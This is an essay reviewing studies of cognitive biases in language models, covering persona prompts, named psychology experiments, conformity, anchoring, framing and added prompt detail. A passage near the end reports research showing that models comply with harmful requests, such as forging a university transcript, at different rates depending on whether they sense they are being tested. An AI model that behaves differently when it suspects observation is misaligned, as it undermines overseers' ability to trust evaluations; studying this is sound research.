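One preference question has two scenarios, which the model answers in the same reply. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between $500 more for certain and an even chance of $1,000 more or nothing. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both scenarios offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first scenario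 and gamble in the second, so a model that does the same counts as human-like. A model that takes the sure amount both times counts as rational, and one that gambles both times counts as neither. Someone who enjoys risk could consistently gamble both times, so the "rational" share on this question partly measures caution.

When the prompt gave them no role, the large recent models tended to give human-like answers to preference questions and rational answers to belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions and mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions.

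Bini and colleagues then added one sentence at the start of the prompt that cast the model either as a rational investor who decides by expected utility or as "a real-world retail investor who makes economic and financial decisions". The table gives the average changes across all twelve models, in percentage points.

| Role | Questions | Rational answers | Human-like answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational investor | Preferences | +4.3 | −4.1 |
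| Rational investor | Beliefs | +3.3 | −0.7 |
| Retail investor | Preferences | −3.9 | +1.5 |
| Retail investor | Beliefs | −0.2 | +0.8 |

These figures are percentage-point changes in a probability, although Bini and colleagues write them with a percent sign. A rise of 4.3 takes a probability from 40% to 44.3%. The changes of +4.3 and −3.9 are significant at the 5% level, and those of +3.3 and −4.1 only at the 10% level. The other four are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

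These effects are small compared with the effect of changing the model. Without any role, replacing an older model with a newer one lowered the share of rational preference answers by about 23 points and raised the share of rational belief answers by about 41 points. The retail investor role also did not clearly make the models more human-like. It lowered the share of rational answers by 3.9 points but raised the human-like share by only 1.5, so by these estimates errors that people don't typically make account for more than half of the drop.

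An average rise of four points could come from large shifts in a few cases rather than a small shift in every model. In the large models, most questions got the same kind of answer all 100 times, and a question that already gets only rational answers leaves no room for improvement. Twelve models and six preference questions make 72 pairs. If the role completely reversed the answers in three pairs and did nothing in the other 69, the average would rise by 4.2 points. The significance levels are also fragile because they depend on how consistent the effect is across only six questions.

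The two roles shifted preference answers in opposite directions, which is the best evidence that the content of the role matters. If any extra sentence about investors had the same effect, both roles would have shifted the answers in the same direction.

### Confidence and reasoning type

To find out how the roles work, Bini and colleagues ran a three-step mediation analysis on the preference questions. Mediation analysis tests whether a cause acts through something in between. With each choice, the model also had to give its confidence from 0 to 1, a short explanation, and a letter for its type of reasoning (A for mostly intuitive, B for mostly analytical).

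1. The role has to change the reports. The rational investor role raised the share of answers labelled analytical by 11.4 points, and the share with a confidence above 0.9 by 6.6 points.
2. The reports have to predict the answers. Answers labelled analytical were 40 points more likely to be rational.
3. The role's own effect has to shrink once the analysis takes the reports into account. It fell from 4.3 points to 0.07.

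If 11.4% of answers switch to the analytical label, and the label goes with a 40-point higher chance of a rational answer, the expected gain is 0.114 × 40, or about 4.6 points, roughly the whole effect. The retail investor role showed the reverse pattern, with fewer analytical labels and less confidence, and its effect shrank from −3.9 points to −0.5.

However, both mediating variables are the model's reports about itself, and the answer template puts them after the choice. A language model writes its reply in order, so the letter B cannot have caused a choice written before it. At best, it is a sign of an earlier process that produced both. The same three results would appear if the model picked the expected-utility option and then labeled it analytical because a rational investor would describe it that way. Testing whether analytical reasoning mediates the effect would require changing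 how the model reasons, instead of asking it afterwards.

### Adding instructions to the role

The one-sentence rational investor role helps a little, and a fuller explanation of rational choice might help more. Bini and colleagues tried two additions to the role, using only the three questions based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose under risk. The role alone had raised rational answers on these questions by 4.0 points.

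One addition was a four-step procedure: list the possible levels of wealth, compute the utility of each, weight each utility by its probability, and add them up. Rational answers fell by about 10 points compared with the role alone, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The prompt also told the model to write out its steps, but the standard template limits the explanation to fewer than 50 words and places it after the choice, so the procedure may have had little chance to influence the answer.

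The other addition was a summary of prospect theory, which GPT-4o had written from the original paper, followed by a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes. Compared with the role alone, rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20. Compared with a prompt with no role, the drop in rational answers would be roughly 25 points.

Bini and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. Alternatively, the model may be reproducing the human answers that the summary describes in detail, despite the warning. They did not test an equally long text on an unrelated subject, which would help separate the two explanations. The summary also wrongly says that people buy insurance because they give too little weight to moderate and high probabilities. In prospect theory, they buy it because they give too much weight to the small probability of a disaster, and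 one of the three questions was about this kind of weighting. The result therefore shows that this text did harm on three questions, but not that useful information does harm.

### Personality prompts

A personality prompt describes a temperament without mentioning rationality. Most researchers use the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and changeable moods). *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (He and Liu, 2025) tested four models for eight biases at temperature 0, using prompts that gave them these traits and their opposites.

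In their anchoring test, the model plays an admissions officer who sees one student's profile and the decision on it, then decides whether to admit another student. The bias score, in percentage points, is the admission rate after an admission minus the rate after a rejection.

| Personality | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 0.8 | −24.3 | 5.9 |
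| Extraverted | 18.3 | 7.8 | −20.9 | 4.8 |
| Agreeable | 33.8 | 11.4 | −26.0 | 2.3 |
| Conscientious | 10.1 | 1.1 | −20.2 | 37.1 |
| Neurotic | 9.7 | 4.1 | −22.7 | 84.0 |
| Open | 16.5 | 8.7 | −24.3 | 2.5 |

The same personality description affected different models very differently. When told to act as a neurotic admissions officer, Llama 3 8B admitted 88.9% of students after an admission and 5.0% after a rejection, while GPT-4o's bias score barely changed. An agreeable personality tripled GPT-4o's bias score and slightly lowered that of Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 70B was more lenient after a rejection than after an admission, whatever its personality.

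Prompts describing opposite traits often did not have opposite effects. In GPT-4o, openness enlarged the anchoring effect by 5.3 points and reversed openness enlarged it by 6.1. Some of the change may therefore come from what the two prompts share, such as describing a person at all, rather than from the trait itself. He and Liu also report that research on people links openness to weaker anchoring, which conflicts with the increase under the openness prompt.

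The framing test gives the misleading impression that personality prompts reduce bias. It asked GPT-4o either whether it would admit a student or whether it would reject the student. Without a personality, GPT-4o admitted 43.8% under the first question and 50.1% under the second, a gap of about 6 points. With any of the five traits, the gap fell below 1 point, which He and Liu count as a reduction in bias. But the personality prompts also cut the admission rate to between 1% and 4%, where a 6-point gap is impossible. With the openness prompt, the rates were 2.9% and 3.7%. On the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0%, that gap is 0.25, the same as without a personality, so the openness prompt did not reduce the framing effect.

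Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied a different bias with similar prompts in *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*. A model rated how relevant documents were to a search. Each batch began with either irrelevant or highly relevant documents and ended with the same moderately relevant ones. Human assessors tend to rate the moderately relevant documents higher when they follow less relevant ones. The bias score is the absolute difference between the average ratings of these final documents after the two openings. Chen and colleagues wrote prompts for the high and low end of each personality trait, and counted in how many of eight set-ups each prompt lowered the score compared with using no personality prompt.

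Prompting for high agreeableness reduced the bias in none of the eight set-ups with GPT-3.5, but in all eight with both Llama 3 models. Across all ten personalities, the prompts reduced the bias in 27 of 80 comparisons for GPT-3.5, 49 for Llama 3 70B and 60 for Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3 8B, high neuroticism reduced it in eight set-ups and low neuroticism in six, so here too opposite traits had similar effects. Chen and colleagues report how often the bias shrank, but not by how much. They also did not check whether the ratings stayed accurate, which matters because a model could eliminate the priming effect by giving every document the same, useless rating.

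### The same role in different models

Researchers who simulate groups of people with language models usually describe each person in ordinary prose and rely on the model to act accordingly. In *CoBRA*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) tested whether such descriptions produce the same level of bias in different models. They compared a shopkeeper from an earlier simulation of a small town, the same man as an economics professor, and no role. Since some research suggests that expertise protects against framing, they expected the economist to be less biased than the shopkeeper.

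The study's version of the disease problem differs from the original by putting both descriptions in one prompt, where programme A "will save 200 people" and programme B "will result in 400 people dying". With 600 people at risk, these outcomes are the same, so a consistent respondent should have no preference. The score runs from −2 (always a strong preference for the negative description) to +2 (always a strong preference for the positive one). Each model answered fifteen scenarios ten times in each role.

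| Model | No role | Shopkeeper | Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Only GPT-4o-mini behaved as expected. It was clearly less biased in the role of an economist than in the role of a shopkeeper or with no role. DeepSeek-V3 was slightly more biased as an economist than as a shopkeeper, and the role hardly changed Mistral 7B's bias.

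Even the GPT-4o-mini result is uncertain. The economist and the shopkeeper differ by 0.33, but given the spread that Liu and colleagues report, a difference between two roles has to reach about 0.34 to be distinguishable from chance. The descriptions also differ in more than the job, because the shopkeeper's begins "John Lin is" and the economist's begins "You are John Lin". The model is given a character's description in one case and his identity in the other. There is firmer evidence that the models' response patterns differed significantly from each other in every role. They also differed without a role, so the descriptions neither caused nor removed the inconsistency. Repeating a simulation with the same characters and a newer model may therefore produce a different amount of bias.

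### Acting a part or showing a disposition

A role may change a model's bias score because it brings out a tendency the model already has, or because the model is following an instruction to write what a person in that role would say. In the second case, the score measures what the model has learned about people such as retail investors or anxious people.

Models can produce a bias on request. Liu and colleagues also tried a prompt that tells the model to pretend to have a bias at a given percentage, and defines what 0% and 100% look like. In four open models, changing the percentage shifted answers to the disease problem by an average of 3.5 points on a scale 4 points wide. When the prompt described the level in words, from no bias to extreme bias, the average range across all the biases they tested was less than 0.26. So the models could act out almost any level of framing effect, but only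 when the prompt defined the level precisely. This does not show that the models have no tendency of their own, but a score obtained in a role cannot reveal it. Liu and colleagues caution that matching a human bias in behaviour does not imply that the model contains the bias internally.

Detailed personas can bring models closer to people for the same reason. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 coins and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Without a persona, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins, whereas people become gradually more likely to accept as the offer rises. The researchers then gave each of 1,000 simulated players the measured traits of a real person. The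 gap between GPT-4o's responses and human ones shrank by about two thirds, and Claude's by more than half. Gemini's shrank by about a quarter with all 21 traits and by almost two thirds with only six. The traits included dislike of having less than others and willingness to punish, which nearly specify how a player will respond to a low offer. The improvement therefore shows that the models can apply such a description, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat an unfair offer without one.

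But obedience does not explain everything, because models sometimes fail to follow a plain instruction. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, estimated GPT-4's attitude to gambles with a standard formula for the subjective value of winning or losing an amount:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

An α below 1 means caution about gains, a β below 1 means risk-seeking about losses, and λ is the extra weight of a loss compared with an equal gain. Telling GPT-4 to be risk-averse or loss-averse changed its valuation of gains only slightly. When it faced losses, telling it not to be risk-averse had the opposite of the intended effect. A single worked example of the desired behaviour succeeded where the instruction had failed. GPT-4 in 2024 may have been unable to translate "loss averse" into a series of choices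 between gambles, and a role such as "rational investor" requires the same kind of translation.

Ross and colleagues also came closest to separating the two readings. They had GPT-4 either play a teenager, a middle-aged person or a senior citizen, or give advice to one. It became less loss averse when it played a teenager, but when it gave advice, it recommended less loss aversion to senior citizens than to the younger groups. This difference is hard to explain if mentioning an age group simply brings out one fixed attitude to losses.

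Leaving out the role does not show whether a bias is the model's own, because developers train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant, which is arguably also a role. A more direct test would be to ask the model to predict how retail investors answer each question, then compare those predictions with its own answers as a retail investor and with real investors' answers. If its answers in the role matched its predictions even where the predictions were wrong about people, it would be acting. If they differed from its predictions and were closer to the answers it gives without a role, some tendency of its own would be affecting them.

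## Naming the experiment, and using its textbook version

Language models learn from text that describes famous psychology experiments and their results. When a model gives the typical human answer, it may have a similar bias, it may be repeating a result from its training text, or it may have recognised the experiment and be answering as a participant is supposed to, even though nobody assigned it that role.

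In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant says which of three lines matches a fourth in length. The task is easy, but several other people, who secretly work with the experimenter, first give the same wrong answer aloud. Asch's participants repeated the wrong answer in about 32% of such trials. If a model reads that everyone else picked the wrong line and then picks it too, its answer is consistent with all three explanations.

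Researchers have debated this for simulated groups. Flint Ashery and colleagues had models play a "naming game", which rewards two players for choosing the same word, and found that the group settled on shared words. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have learned the game and its outcome in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this possibility does not rule out real group dynamics. Both points are sound, and settling the matter requires several versions of the prompt that differ in what the model could recognise.

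### Separating the name from the content

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, built such a set of prompts, called PsyAgentBench. It varies three features of each experiment in a full factorial design:

- **Name.** A named prompt tells the model which experiment it is in, for example a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. A blind prompt presents the same task as a routine exercise.
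- **Content.** The task is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. Strings of symbols replace Asch's lines, made-up commodities replace facts about the world, and a fictional logistics failure replaces the disease outbreak.
- **Persona.** The prompt either has no persona or describes the model in one sentence. The agreeable persona is "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly". The disagreeable one is "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others".

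The released data contain 41,904 trials from seven experiments, all run at temperature 0.7. The conformity experiment used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. The other experiments used only gpt-oss-120B. Bose wrote the invented versions to share as little wording as possible with likely training text, but nobody outside the developers can check what that text contained.

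### Conformity

In the conformity test, the model reads a transcript in which scripted participants all give the same wrong answer, and then gives its own answer. The bias score is the percentage of these trials in which the model gives the group's answer.

| Model | Blind, textbook | Named, textbook | Named, invented | Named and agreeable, textbook | Named and agreeable, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
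| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 46.2% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0% | 83.3% | 39.2% | 96.7% | 85.8% |

Without a persona, naming the experiment raised conformity in gpt-oss-120B from zero to 83.3% and left both Llama models near zero. The gpt-oss model seems to have judged the lines correctly, because in replies that followed the group it stated the correct answer and then chose the group's instead. In one reply, it wrote that it followed the consensus although the correct line was 15 units long. These explanations may not describe what produced the choices, but a simple misreading of the lines would not lead to such explanations.

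With the invented content, the figure for gpt-oss-120B fell to 39.2%. So the name alone can produce conformity on a task the model has probably never read about, though only about half as much as on the textbook task.

With the agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B showed an effect that naming the experiment had not produced on its own. Under named prompts, it conformed in 46.2% of trials with textbook content and 3.8% with invented content. According to Bose, this drop is what we should expect if the model is recalling one particular experiment. Recall cannot be the whole explanation, because the model conformed in only 0.4% of trials when given the same textbook prompt without the persona. The invented task was also harder for the Llama models, which had error rates of up to 10% on it when they answered alone. This probably doesn't explain the drop, since harder questions tend to increase conformity.

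When the content changed, gpt-oss-120B kept 89% of its conformity with the agreeable persona but only 47% without it. Bose takes the 89% as a sign of a more general mechanism. But a sentence about valuing group harmony is close to an instruction to agree, which a model can follow whatever the content. The disagreeable persona, which is close to an instruction to disagree, eliminated conformity in all three models.

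Bose suggests that some of the conformity in earlier studies may have occurred because the prompt named the experiment, but other models conform without the name. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told twelve open models only that they were taking part in a study about answering multiple-choice questions, then listed seven identical wrong answers from other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of the cases where they had answered correctly alone. They conformed most on the tasks that models found hardest. On a version of Asch's task that drew the lines as rows of equals signs, five models conformed more often than humans, whose rate was 32%. All five had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and small models often failed this task even without a group.

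Recent commercial models also conform when the group's answer is plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to choose a word for the gap in a sentence. They then repeated the question with up to ten other participants who all preferred a different word. Ten participants raised the rate at which the models chose that word by 49 percentage points if the models had often produced it themselves, by 30 points if they had never produced it but it meant nearly the same as their favourite, and by zero if its meaning was very different. Several words can fill such a gap acceptably, so following the group is often reasonable, and the 49-point increase is not a measure of error.

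These results suggest that the zeros under Bose's blind prompts occurred partly because the question was easy. A model with high confidence in its answer doesn't follow the group. gpt-oss-120B is unusual because naming the experiment led it to follow the group despite that confidence.

### Anchoring

Naming the experiment made little difference to anchoring in gpt-oss-120B. Whether the model could know the answer mattered far more. On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was exactly 0 with and without the name, and with every persona. On questions about invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model nearly repeated the anchor. In 3 to 4% of these questions, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher. Bose's figure for people is about 0.49.

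Repeating the anchor may be sensible when it is the only number available. Suppose that the model's own estimate $k$ has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and that it treats the anchor $a$ as a report with an error variance of $\tau^2$. The best way to combine them is

$$\text{estimate} = (1 - w)\,k + w\,a, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

If the anchor rises by one unit, the estimate rises by $w$, so $w$ is the anchoring index. The index is close to 0 for a known fact, where $\sigma^2$ is close to 0, and approaches 1 for an invented quantity, where $\sigma^2$ is very large. Both of Bose's results therefore follow without any bias. Giving weight to a number that carries no information, such as the result of spinning a wheel, would be a bias. For such a number, $\tau^2$ is infinite, so the index should be 0 even for someone unsure of the answer.

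The named prompt included a statement that the study was about anchoring bias, which is a reason to distrust the number. Yet without a persona the index rose slightly, from 0.951 to 1.010. This is only weak evidence against the sensible reading, because a model with no other information about the quantity loses nothing by repeating the anchor.

Questions that a model can partly answer would be more informative. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, and that even accurate models follow anchors when their confidence is low. The formula predicts this if low confidence corresponds to a large $\sigma^2$. However, an intermediate average could come from a model ignoring the anchor on some questions and copying it on others, so it does not show partial reliance on the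 anchor.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* varies the source of the number between a random-number generator and a reliable source. Changing the source this way would separate bias from sensible use of the number more directly. The anchors in that test are the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5, so a model that knows the exact answer may reasonably ignore them whatever their source. The test therefore also needs questions of intermediate difficulty.

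### Framing and sunk cost

The framing effect in gpt-oss-120B did depend on the name. The table gives the framing score in percentage points. Bose's human baseline is about 50.

| Prompt | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, textbook | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Named, textbook | 61.9 | 56.2 | −31.9 |
| Blind, invented | 1.9 | 3.7 | −14.4 |
| Named, invented | 78.7 | 53.7 | −45.6 |

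With a blind prompt and no persona, the model chose the sure option nearly every time, whether the outcomes were worded as gains or losses. When the prompt named the experiment and used the textbook scenario, the model still chose the sure option in 99.4% of gain versions but in only 37.5% of loss versions, so these changes made it usually gamble on losses, as people do.

A very strong preference for the sure option could hide a framing effect in the blind condition. The disagreeable persona is a partial check because it lowered the share of sure choices to about half under both wordings. The textbook score was still only 3.7 points, so a large hidden effect is unlikely. But not all models depend on the name in this way, since the six that Chandramouli and Gernand tested with only the scenario had framing scores between 27 and 79.

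Without a persona, gpt-oss-120B showed a larger effect on the invented scenario than on the textbook one. This is evidence against the model repeating the percentages from the original study, which should have made the textbook effect the largest. The model may still have learned that participants in framing experiments take the sure gain and gamble on losses, and may apply that pattern to any scenario. The larger effect on invented content is uncertain, since Bose used one scenario of each kind, and the difference disappears with the agreeable persona (53.7 against 56.2).

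When the prompt named the experiment, the disagreeable persona reversed the framing effect, to −31.9 points with textbook content and −45.6 with invented content. Without the name, the reversal was much smaller or absent. The model may have treated "comfortable disagreeing with others" as an instruction to do the opposite of what participants normally do. It could do this consistently only if it knew the normal result, which the name supplied. If so, the reversal is evidence that the model followed a learned script, and we can learn little from it about how a sceptical person would decide.

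The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue with a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. The score is how much the share of decisions to continue rises when the prompt mentions the earlier spending. It was exactly zero in nine of the twelve versions and within 1.9 points of zero in the other three, compared with about 35 points in people. However, the prompts also stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, which made the right decision obvious. A less one-sided case might give a different result.

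### Refusals and failed adaptations

In the minimal-group experiment, people belong to groups that mean almost nothing, such as those who prefer the painter Klee and those who prefer Kandinsky, and divide rewards between members of the two groups. They usually favour their own. Bose's invented version used nonsense names for the groups and assigned the model to one by a coin flip. Quite often gpt-oss-120B refused to divide anything:

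| Prompt | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, painters | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Named, painters | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Blind, coin flip | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Named, coin flip | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The model refused more often without a persona than with either one, although the two are near opposites. Perhaps any assigned identity makes the task look like a game, but testing that would require a persona without character traits, such as a bare name. Without a persona, naming the experiment increased refusals for the painters and reduced them for the coin flip. Bose suggests that in the fictional case the name makes clear that the task is harmless. Both changes are only slightly larger than chance would produce, so this explanation needs more data.

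When the model did not refuse, it favoured its own group under prompts that named the experiment. With no persona or the agreeable one, the gap between the two groups' shares was 21 to 25% of the points in the painter version and 13 to 15% in the coin-flip version. The disagreeable persona reduced it to about 8%. The human figure is about 35%, but these percentages are hard to compare because the share of answers lost to refusals differed between conditions.

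Bose almost missed the refusals because the software searched for phrases with straight apostrophes while the model wrote curly ones, so the refusals were counted as unreadable replies. The model refused even though Bose asked for answers in JSON, a structured data format. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, got no refusals on a personality questionnaire once they asked for JSON. The difference may be that dividing rewards by group resembles discrimination more than answering a questionnaire does.

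Two other experiments failed as tests of a model. One tested reciprocity, the tendency to return a favour. The agreeable persona agreed to a costly request every time and the disagreeable one almost never, whether or not the other party had done it a favour first. The sentence assigning the persona determined the answer almost entirely, which suggests that the other persona results also show the model following that sentence rather than the effect of a personality.

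The other failure was the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their opinion. Bose compared the model's estimates with the actual share among repeated answers from the same model. Those answers were nearly unanimous, so the estimates were 3.8 to 18.5 points too low. The result therefore doesn't measure how the model judges other people's opinions.

### What the name does

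A name such as "Asch conformity experiment" contains the word "conformity", so the model may have taken it as a request to conform. Another theory is that the model acts out whatever the textbook reports about participants. The results for two other biases count against both theories. Naming a study on anchoring bias did not make gpt-oss-120B anchor on facts it knew, and naming the sunk cost experiment did not produce a sunk cost effect, although the textbook result in both cases is a bias. Both theories leave open why the name had an effect only for conformity and framing.

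Using the wrong name would help to decide between these explanations. If gpt-oss-120B conformed on Asch's task when the prompt called it a study of anchoring, then mentioning a psychology experiment would be enough to make it conform. If it did not, the specific name would matter. A prompt that mentioned Asch but left out the word "conformity" could then help show whether the model was using its knowledge of the experiment or just following the word. Bose proposes tests with wrong names but has not run them.

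A model can recognise an experiment without reproducing its result. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had models take part in published studies and then asked whether they could identify the source. They scored each simulation from 0 to 1 by the probability that the model's data and the human data support the same conclusion. In a study of the tendency to call a harmful side effect intentional but not a helpful one, gpt-oss-120B identified the source in 5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in all of them, yet both scored above 0.99. In the trust game, where one player entrusts money to another, the two models identified the source in 65% and 95% of runs but scored only 0.35 and 0.29. Paraphrasing the materials, or replacing names with generic descriptions, lowered the scores by at most 5.2 points on average. The evidence covers only two studies, but one of the models tested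 is the same one that conformed on request in Bose's work.

A model may still recognise an experiment after its name is removed. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version from September 2026, reports an audit of 576 simulated social studies. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, received the instructions and had to infer the purpose of the simulation. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases overall and in about 84% for studies of conformity. An earlier check with older models gave 50.8%, but it covered only 39 papers, so the difference may partly reflect the choice of studies. A model that can infer the purpose when asked may not use that knowledge when it performs the task.

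In one of the audit's reproductions, hiding the purpose did change the outcome. The original study found that groups of three agents tend toward stable patterns of friendship and hostility, such as two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt stated all the relationships, 60.7% of the groups ended in such a pattern, compared with 34.4% in a redesign where the agents had to infer the relationships from conversation. Conversation alone made almost no difference, but hiding the purpose lowered the share by 26 points and giving the agents varied backgrounds lowered it by 14. This case suggests that recognizing an experiment can contribute to the expected result, although the trust game shows that it doesn't always produce one.

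### Models that detect a test

Demand characteristics, where participants guess the purpose of a study and behave accordingly, may be a less serious problem in people than psychologists have long feared. According to *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), Mummolo and Peterson (2019) found in experiments with more than 12,000 people that telling participants the hypothesis did not change the effects under study. If that holds for the classic experiments too, the jump from 0% to 83.3% in gpt-oss-120B is itself unlike a human reaction.

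Language models can also treat a prompt as a possible test when it isn't labeled as one. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a simple classifier to find the internal activity that accompanies remarks such as "the user might be testing my compliance". They edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken that activity, and measured how often each model carried out harmful requests, such as forging a transcript from a real university.

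Strengthening the activity raised the rate from 36.2% to 56.3% in QwQ-32B and from 12.0% to 27.5% in a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, but only from 20.1% to 22.2% in Qwen3-32B. Weakening it lowered the rate to 28.8% and about 9% in the first two models, but doubled it to 41.8% in Qwen3-32B. These results are better evidence that suspicion affects behaviour than a correlation between the two would be, although the edits to the weights may also have changed other things.

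The experiment is only indirectly relevant to Bose's results. A harmful request creates a conflict between the user's wishes and the model's safety training, while Asch's task has a correct answer and no such conflict. Naming a psychology experiment in the prompt also gives the model more information than a suspicion of being tested would, because the model can recall the expected result from the name. The finding that test awareness can change behaviour in opposite directions in different models still applies, so researchers cannot use the same correction for every model to remove the effect of test awareness from bias scores.

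## Added detail, appeals to rationality and warnings about bias

People who want a sensible answer from a chat model may describe their situation more fully, ask for objectivity, or warn the model against a particular mistake. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested added detail and requests for objectivity on 45 models, from open models with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Psychologists helped write 220 scenarios for eight biases. A program made 25 versions of each scenario by filling its gaps with different jobs, objects and numbers. The models received every version at five levels of detail and gave more than 2.8 million answers.

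### Five levels of detail

One scenario, about whether to take a flight after hearing about a plane crash, tests availability bias, the tendency to judge something likely because it comes easily to mind. The wording in this table is invented but follows the study's description of each level. Each level here keeps the text of the levels above it.

| Level | What it adds | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
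| 1 | The bare question | I just heard about a plane crash. Should I still fly to Denver? |
| 2 | Some context and a clear request | I have a week off and could also drive. Help me decide whether to fly. |
| 3 | Subtasks | List the risks of flying and of driving, compare them, then choose. |
| 4 | The qualities of a good answer | The answer should be objective, accurate and fair to both options. |
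| 5 | True background information | The flight takes two hours and the drive takes two days. |

The bias score is a "resistance" score, which is 1 minus the share of biased answers, so higher is better. These are the averages across models:

| Bias | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.611 | 0.649 | 0.625 | 0.621 | 0.643 |
| Availability | 0.722 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.871 | 0.866 |
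| Confirmation (favouring what fits an existing belief) | 0.870 | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.891 |
| Framing | 0.473 | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.538 | 0.549 |
| Interpretation (reading good or bad intent into an ambiguous event) | 0.555 | 0.611 | 0.605 | 0.651 | 0.640 |
| Overattribution (explaining behaviour by character, not circumstances) | 0.667 | 0.585 | 0.523 | 0.547 | 0.539 |
| Prospect theory (giving up a better average return to avoid a possible loss) | 0.542 | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.625 | 0.630 |
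| Representativeness (judging likelihood by resemblance to a type) | 0.442 | 0.396 | 0.502 | 0.507 | 0.485 |
| Average | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 0.655 | 0.655 |

On average, the share of biased answers fell from 39.0% at level 1 to 34.5% at levels 4 and 5. Availability bias fell the most, by 14.9 points, while anchoring and confirmation bias hardly changed.

Overattribution got worse by almost as much as availability improved. Its score fell by 14.4 points between levels 1 and 3. The paper's abstract gives the increase in this bias as "up to 8.8%", which is too low and doesn't match the difference between any two overattribution scores in the table. Framing improved by 8.8 points between levels 1 and 3, and prospect theory bias improved by 8.8 points between levels 1 and 5, so the abstract's figure may belong to another bias.

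Knipper and colleagues suggest that extra context draws the model's attention to the part of the scenario that elicits overattribution. In their example of this bias, a highly qualified job candidate seems irritable, and the interviewer can either ask whether something is wrong or conclude that the candidate is a poor fit. Asking for objectivity might also contribute to the fall, if the model treats the request as an instruction to judge only observable behaviour. But more than half of the fall (8.2 points) had already happened at level 2, before the prompts asked for objectivity. The result comes from 20 scenarios, and the paper reports significance tests for temperature, model size and reasoning ability but not for the level of detail.

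### Which addition did the work?

Level 1 and level 4 prompts differ in at least three ways: the context, the subtasks and the description of a good answer. Knipper and colleagues say levels 3 and 4 contain "appeals to rationality", because these prompts often ask the model to consider each option carefully and to be objective, accurate and fair. But two thirds of the improvement in availability bias came at level 2, which mainly adds context and a clearer request. The remaining third came almost entirely at level 3, which adds both subtasks and calls for careful thought. Prompts also get longer at every level, and adding the same amount of irrelevant text might have had some of the same effect.

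The effect of the added facts is easier to judge, because level 5 differs from level 4 mainly in including them. The average did not change between the two levels. Knipper and colleagues chose facts that would not themselves suppress or strengthen the bias, so this result doesn't rule out that other facts could help. Including the death rates for flying and driving would probably have changed more answers about the flight, but it would also have supplied the missing knowledge.

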